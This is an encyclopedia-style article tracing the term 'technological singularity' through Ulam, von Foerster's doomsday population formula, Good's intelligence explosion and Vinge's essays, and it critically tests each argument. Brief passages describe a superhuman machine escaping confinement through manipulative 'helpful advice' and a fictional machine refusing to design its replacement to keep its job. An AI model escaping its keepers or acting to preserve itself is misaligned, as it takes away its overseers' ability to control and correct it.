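# The Technological Singularity: Uses of the Term from the Steam Engine to Superhuman AI

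## What "singularity" means and why its meaning is disputed

In writing about technology, a singularity is a point at which change becomes so great or so fast that past experience is no longer a guide to life afterward. Writers have used the word for very different events. Some say that the steam engine brought a singularity, because steam power reordered work, travel and cities in ways few people had foreseen. Others say that a singularity will come with artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. Both claims suggest a break in history, but evidence that steam power caused one does not show that superhuman AI is possible or would cause another.

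The word still causes confusion. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of the executives making such claims had defined the word.

### Three senses of the word

The modest sense covers any invention that changes society in ways few people foresaw, with the steam engine as the usual example. TV Tropes' *The Singularity*, a page on a fan-written site about fiction, groups steam with motor transport and computers as "soft singularities" and contrasts them with "hard" ones, which end human beings as we know them. The site has no authority over the word, but it is decent evidence of how people use it. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the business training organisation Singularity University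 uses the word similarly, for the disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film.

Economists call inventions like the steam engine general-purpose technologies, meaning that many industries use them, they keep improving and they prompt further inventions. Electricity is another example. The modest sense of "singularity" is much broader, since it includes digital photography, which would hardly qualify as a general-purpose technology.

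The growth sense covers a lasting jump in the growth rate of the whole economy. The natural measure is doubling time, or how long output takes to double. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson gave the industrial revolution as an example. World output had doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and came to double about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast. This standard is strict enough that Hanson excluded fire, writing, plastics and even computers, which count as a singularity in the modest sense, because none of them changed the basic growth rate.

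The superhuman sense covers the creation of intelligence well beyond the human level and its consequences. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word, used it in this sense. The related term "superintelligence" means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that AI systems that improve themselves will "quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent" than an ordinary person. Speed is part of this claim, so a machine that took two centuries to become superintelligent would not bear it out.

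A singularity in one sense of the word can occur without a singularity in another. Hanson argued that machines as able as people at most mental work would enormously shorten the time the economy takes to double, partly because a factory can make a machine much faster than a family can raise and educate a worker. That would be a singularity in the growth sense even if no machine were smarter than people. Conversely, a superintelligence that never left a laboratory might have no visible effect on economic output for years.

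In practice, writers switch between these senses. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi found in that period each of the features people expect of a future singularity: exponential but unpredictable growth of technology, upheaval in how people live and think, the end of old limits of space and time, and the fusion of people with machines. In place of a superhuman mind, Shalizi pointed to markets and bureaucracies, vast systems that process information and treat the people inside them as disposable.

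The post is partly a joke, but most of its list does fit the nineteenth century. Intelligence is the weakest fit, and Shalizi conceded that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way that people experience intelligence. A defender of the superhuman sense of the term would add that no bureaucracy has yet designed a more intelligent bureaucracy that then designed a still more intelligent one.

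### The mathematical meaning

Mathematicians used the word "singularity" long before writers on technology did. For them it is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The textbook example is 1/x, which equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001, and has no value when x is 0.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder explained in *What is a singularity?* (2014) why some singularities are worse than others. Multiplying 1/x by x removes its singularity at zero, but no such multiplication can remove an essential singularity. The standard example is exp(−1/x), the number e raised to the power −1/x. As x shrinks towards zero from above, this function goes to zero, and so do its slope and all its higher rates of change. Someone who knew only how the function behaves at that point would wrongly forecast a flat line, when in fact the function rises as soon as x is above zero.

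This matters for the technological use because the earliest known example, from 1958, contains the phrase "essential singularity". Hossenfelder took the phrase to refer to a failure of prediction, which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Many later writers did have runaway quantities in mind. Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse here because both look explosive on a chart. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, while the percentage rate of hyperbolic growth rises as the quantity gets larger. Only hyperbolic growth has a finite-time singularity, a date at which the formula gives an infinite value.

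Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every 10 years. Another follows 100/(T−t), where t is the year and T is 100, so it also starts at 1.

| Year (t) | Doubles every 10 years | 100/(100−t) | Time until 100/(100−t) doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 years |
| 50 | 32 | 2 | 25 years |
| 75 | 181 | 4 | 12.5 years |
| 87.5 | 431 | 8 | 6.25 years |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 6 months |
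| 99.9 | 1,017 | 1,000 | 18 days |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | none |

The hyperbolic quantity doubles whenever the time left before year 100 halves, so its doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5 and so on. This endless series of intervals adds up to exactly 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The exponential quantity takes 10 years for every doubling, so infinitely many doublings would take for ever, and its value is finite at any date.

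*Financial bubbles* (2014) gives a similar example. A population of two starts growing at 2 per cent a year, and the growth rate doubles each time the population does. The first doubling takes 34.65 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the population reaches infinity after 69.3 years.

In the table, the exponential quantity is larger for almost the whole century, and the hyperbolic one overtakes it only about five weeks before the end. Size or speed alone therefore does not show which kind of growth is under way. The hyperbolic formula also still gives values after year 100. In year 110 it gives −10, which is meaningless for a population or an economy.

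The growth rate is constant in exponential growth and directly proportional to size in hyperbolic growth, according to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017). In the table, the exponential quantity always grows at about 7 per cent a year. The hyperbolic quantity grows at a yearly rate of 1 per cent when its size is 1, 2 per cent when its size is 2, and 100 per cent when its size is 100.

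A single equation covers both cases. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a model in which knowledge X grows at the rate

dX/dt = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The excess over 1 can be tiny, though the date then moves further off. With X starting at 1 and g at 0.02, the singularity falls in year 50 if φ is 2 and in year 500 if φ is 1.1.

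A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a coming singularity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out. Suppose that some measure of machine intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month for a year, the measure would end up about 310 times as large as it began. But it would still be finite, and it would remain finite in every later month if the pattern continued. A singularity requires the growth rate to rise fast enough for infinitely many doublings to occur before a fixed date, and a steady rise is too slow.

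No real quantity reaches infinity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) gives a reason why population cannot. The characteristic time of growth (one divided by the growth rate) has fallen from about 2,800 years to 64 over human history, and on a hyperbolic curve it would keep falling to zero. But people take time to grow up and have children, so the population has to leave the curve once the time left before the singular date is comparable to a human lifespan. Sandberg lists infinite progress among the meanings of "technological singularity" and remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. Sandberg also warns against dismissing every claim about a singularity as unphysical on the assumption that it must involve a literal infinity.

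### The physical meaning and the event horizon

Physicists use "singularity" for a place where their best theory stops working. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, some paths through space and time end. A traveller on such a path would "run out of world" after a finite time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* puts it. The theory gives infinite curvature at the centre of a black hole, and many physicists take that as a sign that the theory is flawed. An essay from the Institute for Advanced Study cites a precedent in an early model of the atom, which also had singularities. Nobody believed in them, and within a few decades physicists had worked out quantum theory, which describes atoms without them.

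A black hole's event horizon is the boundary around the central singularity from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape. *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* calls the centre a double mystery, since the physics there is unknown and the horizon hides it from view. That may be why writers on technology so often conflate the two. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes the popular idea as a "cultural event horizon", and *The Singularity is Nonsense* criticises accounts of Vinge's idea for wavering between a horizon and a breakdown.

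Comparing the technological singularity to a black hole's horizon makes a different claim from comparing it to a breakdown in physical theory. Nothing special happens to travellers at the horizon, except that they cannot return. The laws of physics hold on both sides, and only people outside are unable to see in. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* includes a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that someone who falls into a black hole glides across the horizon while everything seems the same as before. A society could likewise pass a point of no return without noticing, but it ought to notice a breakdown, because forecasts that used to work would start to fail. Many accounts of the technological singularity include a prediction horizon, a point beyond which nobody in the present can foresee the future, and it is often unclear which image the writer intends.

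Hossenfelder concluded that the technological singularity has nothing to do with singularities in mathematics or physics. A commenter called Xerxes objected that if better tools make it faster to build the next ones, the equation for progress goes to infinity at a finite date. Xerxes took this to show that the theory of progress has broken down, much as general relativity does inside a black hole. Hossenfelder replied that a theory that goes to infinity has merely left the range where it applies, and that the complaint was about the word, not the idea.

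The two positions are closer than they sound, since both treat the infinity as a defect of the model. The metaphor then implies only that a growth formula which fits today will stop fitting before a certain date. That would be true whether growth slowed or leaped.

### Coherence and prediction

Every use of the word raises two questions. The first, coherence, is whether the writer uses it to name one thing without contradiction. The second, prediction, is whether the writer can say what people would observe and when, and what would refute the claim.

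The idea of a singularity is most obviously at risk of incoherence when unpredictability is part of its definition. TV Tropes, for example, says that predictions of life after a singularity are impossible by definition. Anyone who accepts that and then forecasts universal wealth or human extinction has contradicted the definition. Transpolitica replies that people can be ignorant about one thing and confident about another. If a nuclear bomb were wired to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, nobody could predict when it would explode, but everyone would know the result would be devastating. The reply is logically sound, but the analogy is weaker because people know what nuclear bombs do from having exploded them, and nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence. A coherent version of the claim has to specify which features of the future become unforeseeable and which do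 not.

The modest sense is poorly suited to prediction. Historians can judge afterwards that an invention changed society in ways few foresaw, but a person who describes such changes in advance has begun to foresee them. The growth sense works better because it refers to a statistic, the doubling time of world output, and a prediction can be proved wrong if that statistic doesn't change.

Hyperbolic growth allows a sharper test. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating φ from data by measuring how a system's rate of improvement changes as its capability rises. If a tenfold rise in capability comes with a tenfold rise in the rate of improvement, φ is 1 and growth is exponential; if it comes with a hundredfold rise, φ is 2, as in the table. Growth passes the test if the estimate exceeds 1 by more than the statistical error. A claim of singularity also requires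 that no outside limit, such as a shortage of resources, prevents it.

Even this test needs care. When a quantity x grows at the rate x log x, the estimate is always a little above 1 (about 1.07 when x is a million), but x never becomes infinite. The estimate would have to stay above 1 by some fixed margin. The choice of scale also matters: if one researcher measures a capability that grows exponentially and another measures its logarithm, the second will report a straight line, and it is far from obvious which is measuring intelligence.

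That difficulty is worst for the superhuman sense. Thorstad's "orders of magnitude" are factors of ten, and people have no agreed unit in which one mind is ten times as intelligent as another. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming tasks and a deadline. For example, events could refute the prediction that machines will outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work by a given year. The prediction that progress will soon become too fast to comprehend is refutable only if the forecaster adds how soon, how fast, and who won't be able to comprehend it.

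## Accelerating progress, a population formula and Good's machine, 1958–1965

The idea of a technological singularity began as three separate claims published between 1958 and 1965: a remark about the pace of progress, a formula for world population, and an argument about machines that design better machines.

### Von Neumann's remark

The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years, then wrote a memoir of von Neumann's life and work, *John von Neumann*. In it, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. Ulam wrote that because of these trends humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

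That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam didn't say when it took place, and it's unclear from his wording which of the two men came up with "essential singularity". The claim is that technology is speeding up and that this seems to lead towards a break. It includes no date, measure of progress or account of what comes afterwards, so no evidence could count against it.

It also doesn't mention intelligent machines. This is a bit surprising, because von Neumann worked on electronic computers and spent the last years of his life on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the memoir. The sentence just before the famous one is about von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), also thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intellect.

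Von Neumann's own writing supports the same interpretation. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay "Can We Survive Technology?", he argued that the industrial revolution had been fairly safe since the mid-eighteenth century because it could spread over ever more territory, but that by the mid-twentieth century it had filled the globe. Technology could go on advancing, but in a world too small and too badly organised for it. If this was the subject of his conversation with Ulam, the break they had in mind was probably political.

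Ulam also compared von Neumann's way of forecasting to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. It cannot extend a function through an essential singularity. This limit fits Hossenfelder's reading of the phrase as a failure of prediction, though any reading is a guess about one sentence in a memoir.

### A formula for world population

The second claim had both a measure and a date. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two students published it in the journal Science under the full title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the growth rate of a population, meaning births minus deaths per head. Biologists usually assume that this rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded animals compete for food. The population then levels off, as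 fruit flies in a milk bottle do. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

growth rate = aN^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants to be estimated from data. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times N:

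dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1+1/k) and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a/k)(T − t)

where t is the year and T is a constant. As t approaches T, the right side shrinks to zero, and the left side can only do that if N goes to infinity. Solving for N gives the formula:

N = K/(T − t)^k, where K = (k/a)^k

Von Foerster and colleagues fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit had T at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, K at 179 billion and k at 0.99:

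N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Since k is so close to 1, the formula gives almost exactly the hyperbolic growth of 100/(T−t), with a growth rate nearly proportional to population. Von Foerster and colleagues had described the dependence on population as "weak", but it was strong in the data. Each doubling takes about half the time left before T, so under the formula population doubles in the 34 years after 1960 and again in the next 17.

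The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.07 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | 14% |

For decades, the formula's predictions were too low. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), it did better than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s, and population fell below its predictions only around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still above the formula's prediction in 1994. The difference between the two accounts hardly matters, since the actual and predicted populations were so close at that point.

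### Why population left the curve

The growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026). Nobody knew this at the time. In Cohen's view, von Foerster got the analysis right just as it stopped being valid. Actual population was about 8 per cent above von Foerster's curve in 1960 and 13 per cent above it in 1975, so even with slower growth it did not fall below the curve until the 1990s.

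The demographer Dean Spears, also in Último Segundo, says the formula was based on a mistaken explanation of the boom. Population had shot up mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. That source of growth has a limit, because a death rate cannot fall below zero.

In their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues thought that halving the birth rate would stop population growth. If so, and if population was growing at about 1.5 per cent a year, births were adding about 3 per cent a year. Without a rise in the birth rate, population could not have grown faster than that even if nobody had died. The formula requires 3 per cent growth by 1994 and far more after that. By this rough calculation, falling mortality alone could not have kept population on the curve.

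The formula had no term for how many children people want. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily. In Heute's *Physiker sagte Weltuntergang für 13. November voraus* (2026), the demographer Dalkhat Ediev attributes the fall to prosperity, better education and changed ways of life.

According to Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), demographers also made the simpler objection that a pregnancy alone takes nine months. Under the formula, the population's doubling time falls below nine months during 2025.

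### How the authors meant the date

According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't believe people would multiply to infinity in 66 years, and was using the equation to show that accelerating growth must end in trouble. The proposed remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature.

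The exact day was partly a joke. According to Kosmo, von Foerster picked a memorable Friday the 13th from within the margin of error, and 13 November was also his birthday. The printed best estimate, 2026.87, falls in mid-November. With an error of 5.5 years either way, the second decimal place is not statistically meaningful, so either the match is a coincidence or the constants were chosen to fit the joke.

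Readers at the time were unsure how to take it. Some wrote to Science to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended it with a straight face. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern reports finding in von Foerster's papers an early draft that had humanity "choke" to death, where the published version has it "squeezed". He also found that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter before learning that it was itself a joke. Others took the formula at face value. SciTechDaily notes that a chemical industry witness cited it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 to argue for using pesticides, and that it came up in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court in 1971.

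On 13 November 2026 about 8.3 billion people were alive, and current projections in Kosmo put the population peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026), many of them laughed at the forecast, but they also debated whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent one. This case is weak evidence that such warnings help. The world did roughly what von Foerster and colleagues recommended, as SciTechDaily points out, but if Ediev is right about prosperity and education, most of that would have happened anyway.

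### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In the 1960 formula, growth feeds on itself through people. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, reads it as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. On this reading, slower population growth "cancelled" the singularity, and AI might bring it back by turning money into researchers. This is a later interpretation, since the formula has no term for technology, let alone for thinking machines. (Economists have since fitted similar curves to economic output.)

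The British statistician I. J. Good had already described a loop that doesn't need a growing population. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The best-known version is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument goes like this:

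1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

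Step 3 looks reasonable. If people designed the first such machine, and it is much better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work. However, the definition compares the machine with any single person, while a whole community of engineers would probably have built it.

Step 4 does not follow from the definition alone. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 150, and each later gain is half the one before. The next machines score 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 200. The argument also works only if designing and building each machine is quick. Philosophers have since questioned this step closely.

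Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as finding information. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave no real argument for this. The same essay defines "explosive" development as far faster than any science has ever seen. Such development need not become infinite, so Good's explosion differs from a finite-time singularity. In a note printed after the essay, an associate editor of the book added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and gave psychical research as an example.

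Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. That would answer Bowden if true, but the factor of two is a guess. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

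In 1962 Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. His 1965 forecast was looser. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, which would learn from reward and punishment somewhat as a child does. Apart from his idea that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons, this was an impressive sketch of how AI would develop.

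The century ended without such a machine. This doesn't refute Good's forecast of "more probable than not", since events with a 60 per cent chance of happening fail to happen four times in ten. But it is evidence that he underestimated how hard the problem was. It doesn't affect the four-step argument, which is about what would happen if the machine existed.

### What a good fit to the past supports

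Only the population claim rested on data, and the data supported part of it. Population had grown faster than exponentially for a long time. Ediev, in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, calls the agreement between the formula and the data exceptional from 1600 until about the mid-twentieth century. A demographer in 1960 who assumed a constant growth rate for simplicity would have been ignoring good evidence.

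But other rules fit the same data just as well. In one such rule, the growth rate follows the formula until it reaches 2 per cent a year and then stays there. The formula doesn't reach 2 per cent until 1977, so this rule matches all 24 estimates exactly as closely as the original does. It gives about 8.8 billion people in 2020, compared with 26.6 billion from the original, and has no singularity. Nobody could have told the two rules apart from the data up to 1960, so choosing between them required knowing why population was growing.

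The margin of 5.5 years measures only how precisely the data fix the date if the formula is true. Von Foerster and colleagues reported that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These forecasts become more accurate only in comparison with the date from the authors' own curve, which no event had confirmed.

They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last data point. That is true in calendar years but misleading, because on their curve population doubled about five times between the year 0 and 1960 and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 67 years. Extending the curve backwards should also have been a warning. It puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, which they cheerfully noted is far longer than the age of the universe.

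The economist Javier Birchenall says in Tiroler Tageszeitung that the mathematics was fine but that it was a mistake to treat temporary demographic changes as universal laws. According to Heute, he illustrated this with an opposite forecast, in which the last people would be gone by 5 May 3108 if the world's population shrank at Japan's current rate.

The curve supported only one firm prediction, that the trend would end before 2026, and world population departed from it about 60 years before that date. This neither supports nor weakens Good's argument, because his argument doesn't extrapolate a trend. Testing it would require evidence about how much each generation of machines can improve the next, and there was none in 1965.

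## Vinge and greater-than-human intelligence, 1983–2008

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave "singularity" the meaning it most often has in writing about AI. Ulam's sentence was about the pace of technology in general, but Vinge tied the word to a single cause, the creation of minds more intelligent than any human.

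Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used "singularity" in connection with greater-than-human intelligence in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In January 1983 he published a one-page opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the piece, in which Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. By 2008 he was talking about the event horizon instead. Writers on technology tend to conflate the two images.

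Vinge also put the idea into fiction. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999) describes a set of Vinge's stories from the mid-1980s in which a few characters, cut off from the flow of time, return to find that everyone else has vanished. They work out that innovations had been taking years, then months, then days, until the record stopped. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that this would really happen within his readers' lifetimes.

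### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge presented the full argument at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
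- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably an easier route to greater-than-human intelligence than pure AI, because it starts from minds that already work.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the four had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76 per cent. But Vinge said that the first three depend on better computer hardware. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with his notes from 2003, Vinge (2013) added that the fourth does too, indirectly. A halt in hardware progress could therefore block all four, so the real chance might be much lower.

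The amplification routes also make it hard to tell when the event has happened. In 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably "max any written intelligence test in existence". If test scores were the standard, the singularity would already have happened. He obviously didn't think it had. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) set a far higher standard, requiring creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

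### Why progress would quicken

Good had argued that better machines would design still better ones, but said little about why each step should be quick. The 1993 essay offers a reason. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. People can imagine what would happen if they did one thing or another, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would outpace people in turn, and could use some of that speed to design their successors.

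This is a good explanation of why thinking would get faster. How much faster progress as a whole would get depends on how much of it consists of thinking. If a project takes eight months of thought and two months of building and testing, instantaneous thought would cut it to two months, which is a large speedup, but fivefold rather than thousands of times.

Vinge called the result "an exponential runaway". He described each new kind of mind arriving on a "still-shorter time scale", which sounds more like hyperbolic growth, but he was not predicting a literal infinity. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) noted that nothing need become infinite at a singularity.

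Vinge also distinguished between two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a humanlike mind that runs very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at high speed, which would probably not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of thought.

Weak superhumanity is enough for some of his conclusions. For example, he argued against the engineer Eric Drexler that nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine in confinement. A mind a million times faster than its keepers would live through ten years in a little over five minutes of their time, and could use those years to devise "helpful advice" that would also set it free. But his claim that the world after the Singularity would be beyond human understanding depends on strong superhumanity. The argument about speed doesn't show that strong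 superhumanity would follow, because a fast human-like mind might not discover how to build a better kind of mind.

### The wall across the future

According to the 1993 essay, science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effects. More and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their own extrapolations led to it within a few decades. Even empires within the solar system now seemed like something only post-humans would build, as galactic empires once had.

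Vinge told Blaschke he found this sad, since neither he nor his readers were post-human. Writers could get round the wall by having a disaster set technology back to a level they could describe. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge divided space into "Zones" that limit how far technology can progress. Other authors keep superhuman minds offstage, or leave them out.

The wall is weak evidence about the future. It shows that people find it hard to write about minds greater than their own, and novelists also need characters readers can follow. Only writers who already expect superhuman minds run into the wall, so it can't be a reason to expect them.

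### Why a steam engine is different

Vinge told Blaschke that creating beings smarter than people would be "qualitatively different from other technical advances". Vinge (2010) contrasted it with the industrial revolution and the development of agriculture, arguing that the most powerful players afterwards would be more intelligent than humans. He had written in 1993 that without superhuman minds, people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

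In the 2005 talk he set the singularity beside a series of other radical changes. The list began with three inventions: the printing press, agriculture and fire. It went on to Ulam's idea of incomprehensibly rapid progress, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and the beginning of life on Earth. Vinge thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest analogy. (By 2010 he had come to prefer the Cambrian explosion, about half a billion years ago, when a great variety of complex life appeared in what was, for evolution, a short time.)

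The reasoning behind this choice is clearest in a 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. "A goldfish could not understand what we are doing here this afternoon," Vinge said.

This sets the steam engine apart, as explaining one to a Roman builder would show. He has seen water boil, and he could learn that steam takes up far more room than water, that it can push a piston, and that a rod and crank can use that push to turn a wheel. He could then follow an account of pumps, mills, railways and factory towns. He would be amazed, and he could not have foreseen most of it, but he would understand it because people with minds like his built the engine and lived with the results.

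Vinge claims that people after a singularity would be in the position of a goldfish having an interview explained to it. The goldfish has no language, and no idea of a question, a listener or a century. Neither a patient teacher nor more facts would help it understand, because it lacks the kind of mind that could use them.

This is a much stronger condition than the modest sense of the word requires. A singularity in Vinge's sense could not be explained even afterwards, unlike the effects of steam power, which were hard to foresee but which historians can now explain.

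The two conditions are easy to confuse. A 2008 column in the San Francisco Bay Guardian took "singularity" to mean the point where technology and culture become incomprehensible to people from the past, and gave airplanes as an example for people of the 1700s. It proposed testing whether a device is revolutionary by asking if you could explain it in a few sentences to people living 100 years ago. An airplane might pass as revolutionary on that test, but it is far from a singularity in Vinge's sense. People in the 1700s knew about birds, kites and, from 1783, balloons, so a few minutes of explanation would give them the general idea.

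The weak step in the argument is the comparison of people to goldfish. Critics soon pointed out that people can reason abstractly and goldfish can't, so the gap between a superhuman mind and a person might be more like the gap between an expert and a child. An essay on the site Reactor objected instead that inventions improve for a while and then level off, so the future will never be like "explaining Worldcon to a goldfish" (Worldcon is a science-fiction convention). That may well be true of the essay's examples, toasters and microwaves, but it doesn't address Vinge's claim about what would follow if people created superhuman minds.

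Hans Moravec, a roboticist who heard Vinge use the word "singularity" in 1982, agreed with him on everything except the word. He said that those who took part in the change would find it smooth and clear, and that he intended to "ride that curve". Vinge told Orban that unintelligibility might be moot if people became smarter along the way, so the claim applies to people who stay as they are.

Vinge made this claim more strongly at some times than at others. In a 1995 Wired interview, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes, he called things beyond the singularity "completely unknowable". In the 2005 talk he called them "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", and in 2007 he said they were as unimaginable "as opera is to a flatworm". The 2005 version is the easiest to defend, because a few correct predictions about the world after a singularity would refute "completely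 unknowable" but not "less knowable".

### Hard and soft takeoff

In 1993 Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine. He later named the possible speeds. In his 2003 notes, a hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman control within a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In the 2005 talk, a hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. He had no name in either account for a transition of intermediate length, such as six months.

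In the essay *Signs of the singularity* (2008), in a passage that Gizmodo excerpted, he gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. One was the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he told Orban, had reached nearly all the vulnerable computers within about 20 minutes. Slammer shows how fast software can spread over a network, but it only copied itself to existing machines. A takeoff requires software that improves its own design, which Slammer did not do.

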